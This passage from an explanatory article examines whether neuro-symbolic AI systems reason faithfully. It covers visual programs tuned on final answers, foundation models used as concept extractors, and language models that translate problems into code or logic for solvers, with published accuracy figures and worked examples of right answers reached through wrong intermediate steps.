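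Training with the same formula can also reinforce a mistake. Suppose only the chair is plastic, but the model gives a probability of 0.30 for the laptop and 0.10 for the chair. The probability of "yes" is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. A small increase in the laptop's probability raises this by 0.9 times that increase, compared with 0.7 times for the chair. Training on the label "yes" therefore favors raising the laptop's probability over the chair's, which is how a reasoning shortcut can begin. The tools initially matched their names, but tuning on final answers doesn't guarantee that they still will.

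Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on sentences about pairs of photographs. Wan and colleagues did not score the intermediate answers in these comparisons, so the gains don't show whether the tools became more accurate at their own jobs. Two other results bear on this indirectly:

- **Transfer to another dataset.** Tools tuned on GQA raised VisProg's accuracy on a different dataset from 40.6% to 44.7%. Tuning an ordinary model on GQA without programs raised its accuracy there from 41.0% to 42.7%. Tricks that worked only for GQA's questions would probably not have transferred this well.
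- **Training with spoiled programs.** The researchers deliberately spoiled some training programs by swapping in the wrong tools or inputs. With a fifth of them spoiled, accuracy on GQA still reached 54.6%, and with half spoiled it reached 53.6%. Wan and colleagues present this as robustness. It also means that a better final score is weak evidence that the tools learned from sensible steps.

Training starts with programs that call only one vision tool. This should limit the danger, because that tool's output can usually be checked directly against the final label. Developers who tune tools this way could measure the remaining risk by labelling a sample of intermediate results before and after tuning.

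### Ready-made models as concept extractors

The same idea applies to models with a fixed rule, such as the driving model. A developer could use a large pretrained model, often called a *foundation model*, to detect whether an image shows a red light, and pass the result to the rule. The foundation model learned what "red light" means from a vast range of text and images. It can be wrong, but it was not trained with the stopping rule, so that rule could not have led it to confuse red lights with pedestrians.

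*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* argues that ready-made foundation models should replace most training of concept extractors. It compares the best ready-made extractor with the best trained one on five tasks. For cases where only the trained system answered correctly, it also checks whether that system's symbols were correct.

| Task | Advantage of training, in percentage points | Correct symbols when only the trained system was right |
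|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | +11 | – |
| Handwritten arithmetic | +25 | – |
| Family relations in a text | −39 | 0% |
| Leaf species | +31 | 16% |
| Artificial scenes (CLEVR) | −15 | 14% |

Training still gave higher accuracy on three of the five tasks, though the gap generally narrowed as the ready-made models got larger. On the leaf task, much of this advantage seems to come from symbols that people can't see in the pictures. When people judged these cases, most disagreed with the trained system about the leaf's edge and shape, and they did not agree with one another about its texture.

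The last column somewhat overstates the case because it covers only questions that the ready-made system got wrong. In one example about family relations, that system read the text correctly, but the program's rules could not derive the right answer from the correct facts. With those rules, a system could answer correctly only by using wrong symbols. Ready-made extractors do have a real advantage here, because their wrong answers expose the fault in the rules, whereas training on final answers can hide it by distorting the symbols.

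Chen and colleagues tested VLC, a simple system of this kind. A vision-language model lists the digits or shapes in an image, and a fixed logical circuit applies the rule.

| Task | Concepts correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two three-digit numbers | 54.5% | 54.6% |
| Comparing three shapes | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| Comparing seven shapes | 62.4% | 92.2% |

In the addition task, nearly every misreading changes the sum, so the quality of the concepts can be judged from the answers. This is not true of the task with seven shapes, where one pair of same-shaped objects with different colours is enough to make the answer "no", so a mistake about another object often makes no difference. If the concept score counts images in which the model read everything correctly, as the figures for addition suggest, then the model gave a right answer from a wrong description for about 30% of all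 images.

### Translating a problem for a solver

Researchers use much the same design for problems in text. A language model translates a problem into a program or a set of logical formulas, and ordinary software computes the answer. In *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) count a 2023 proposal by Lyu and colleagues among the early versions. The aim was to avoid calculation errors and ensure that the written steps were the ones that produced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the language model only has to break the problem into steps that a computer can run.

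Programs can leave out even those steps. Al-Khalili and colleagues sorted programs for school mathematics problems by whether they used a recognisable mathematical method. Of GPT-4's programs, 26% did not, compared with 14% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Qwen2.5. These figures are approximate because the automatic classifier agreed with human judges 81% of the time. Most of GPT-4's cases were searches through all the possible answers, which at least show how the computer found the result. StarCoder2, an older model, wrote programs that returned a result without any working 16% of the time. A program that consists of "return 12" runs exactly as written, but the language model chose the answer before the program ran. On harder problems, the share of programs without a mathematical method roughly doubled for the GPT models and Qwen2.5.

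Translation into logic has a different weakness. In LINC, a system that *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) examines, a language model translates statements into logical formulas, and a program called Prover9 works out whether the conclusion follows. Suppose one statement is "Every student owns a laptop", and the language model confuses "if" with "and":

- **Correct translation:** for every x, if x is a student, then x owns a laptop.
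- **Wrong translation:** for every x, x is a student and x owns a laptop.

If Ana is a student, the solver concludes that she owns a laptop with either translation. If Bob owns a laptop, the solver should find that the statements don't determine whether he is a student, but with the wrong translation it proves that he is. The proof is valid and anyone can check it, but it relies on a premise that isn't in the original statements.

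Clark and Katz (2026) conclude in *FOL-Proof* that using a solver moves errors into the translation instead of removing them. A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning, so *NL2LOGIC* (2026), which achieves almost perfect syntax, measures accuracy of meaning separately. There seems to be no count for logic as direct as the 33% for visual programs, so it is hard to say how often a right answer comes from a wrong translation.

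Higher accuracy can come with less faithful reasoning. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compares how well language models and solvers judge whether a statement follows from a legal contract. The language models scored higher, partly because they relied on assumptions that the contract did not contain. The solver often found that the statement did not follow, because the formulas lacked the necessary assumption. The study identifies translation into formulas as the main bottleneck.

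Clark and Katz try to check each translation without relying on another language model. Their system derives a sentence's possible meanings from a handwritten grammar of English, then uses a solver to test whether the translation is logically equivalent to one of them. Everyday sentences are often ambiguous, so the system has to allow for several meanings. For example, "Every student read a book" may or may not mean that they all read the same one. An audit that Clark and Katz cite found more than one legitimate reading for up to 48% of sentences in such datasets.

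If the grammar can't handle a sentence or the search is incomplete, the system abstains. All the final answers were correct on the reasoning problems whose translations it accepted. Its feedback can also help language models repair rejected translations. They fixed 4.8% without feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when they were also given the closest meaning that the grammar allowed.

The perfect score excludes problems on which the system abstained, so the system's practical value depends on how many problems it can handle. The system also checks one sentence at a time, so it can detect that a formula misstates a clause in a contract, but not that the argument needs an unstated assumption.
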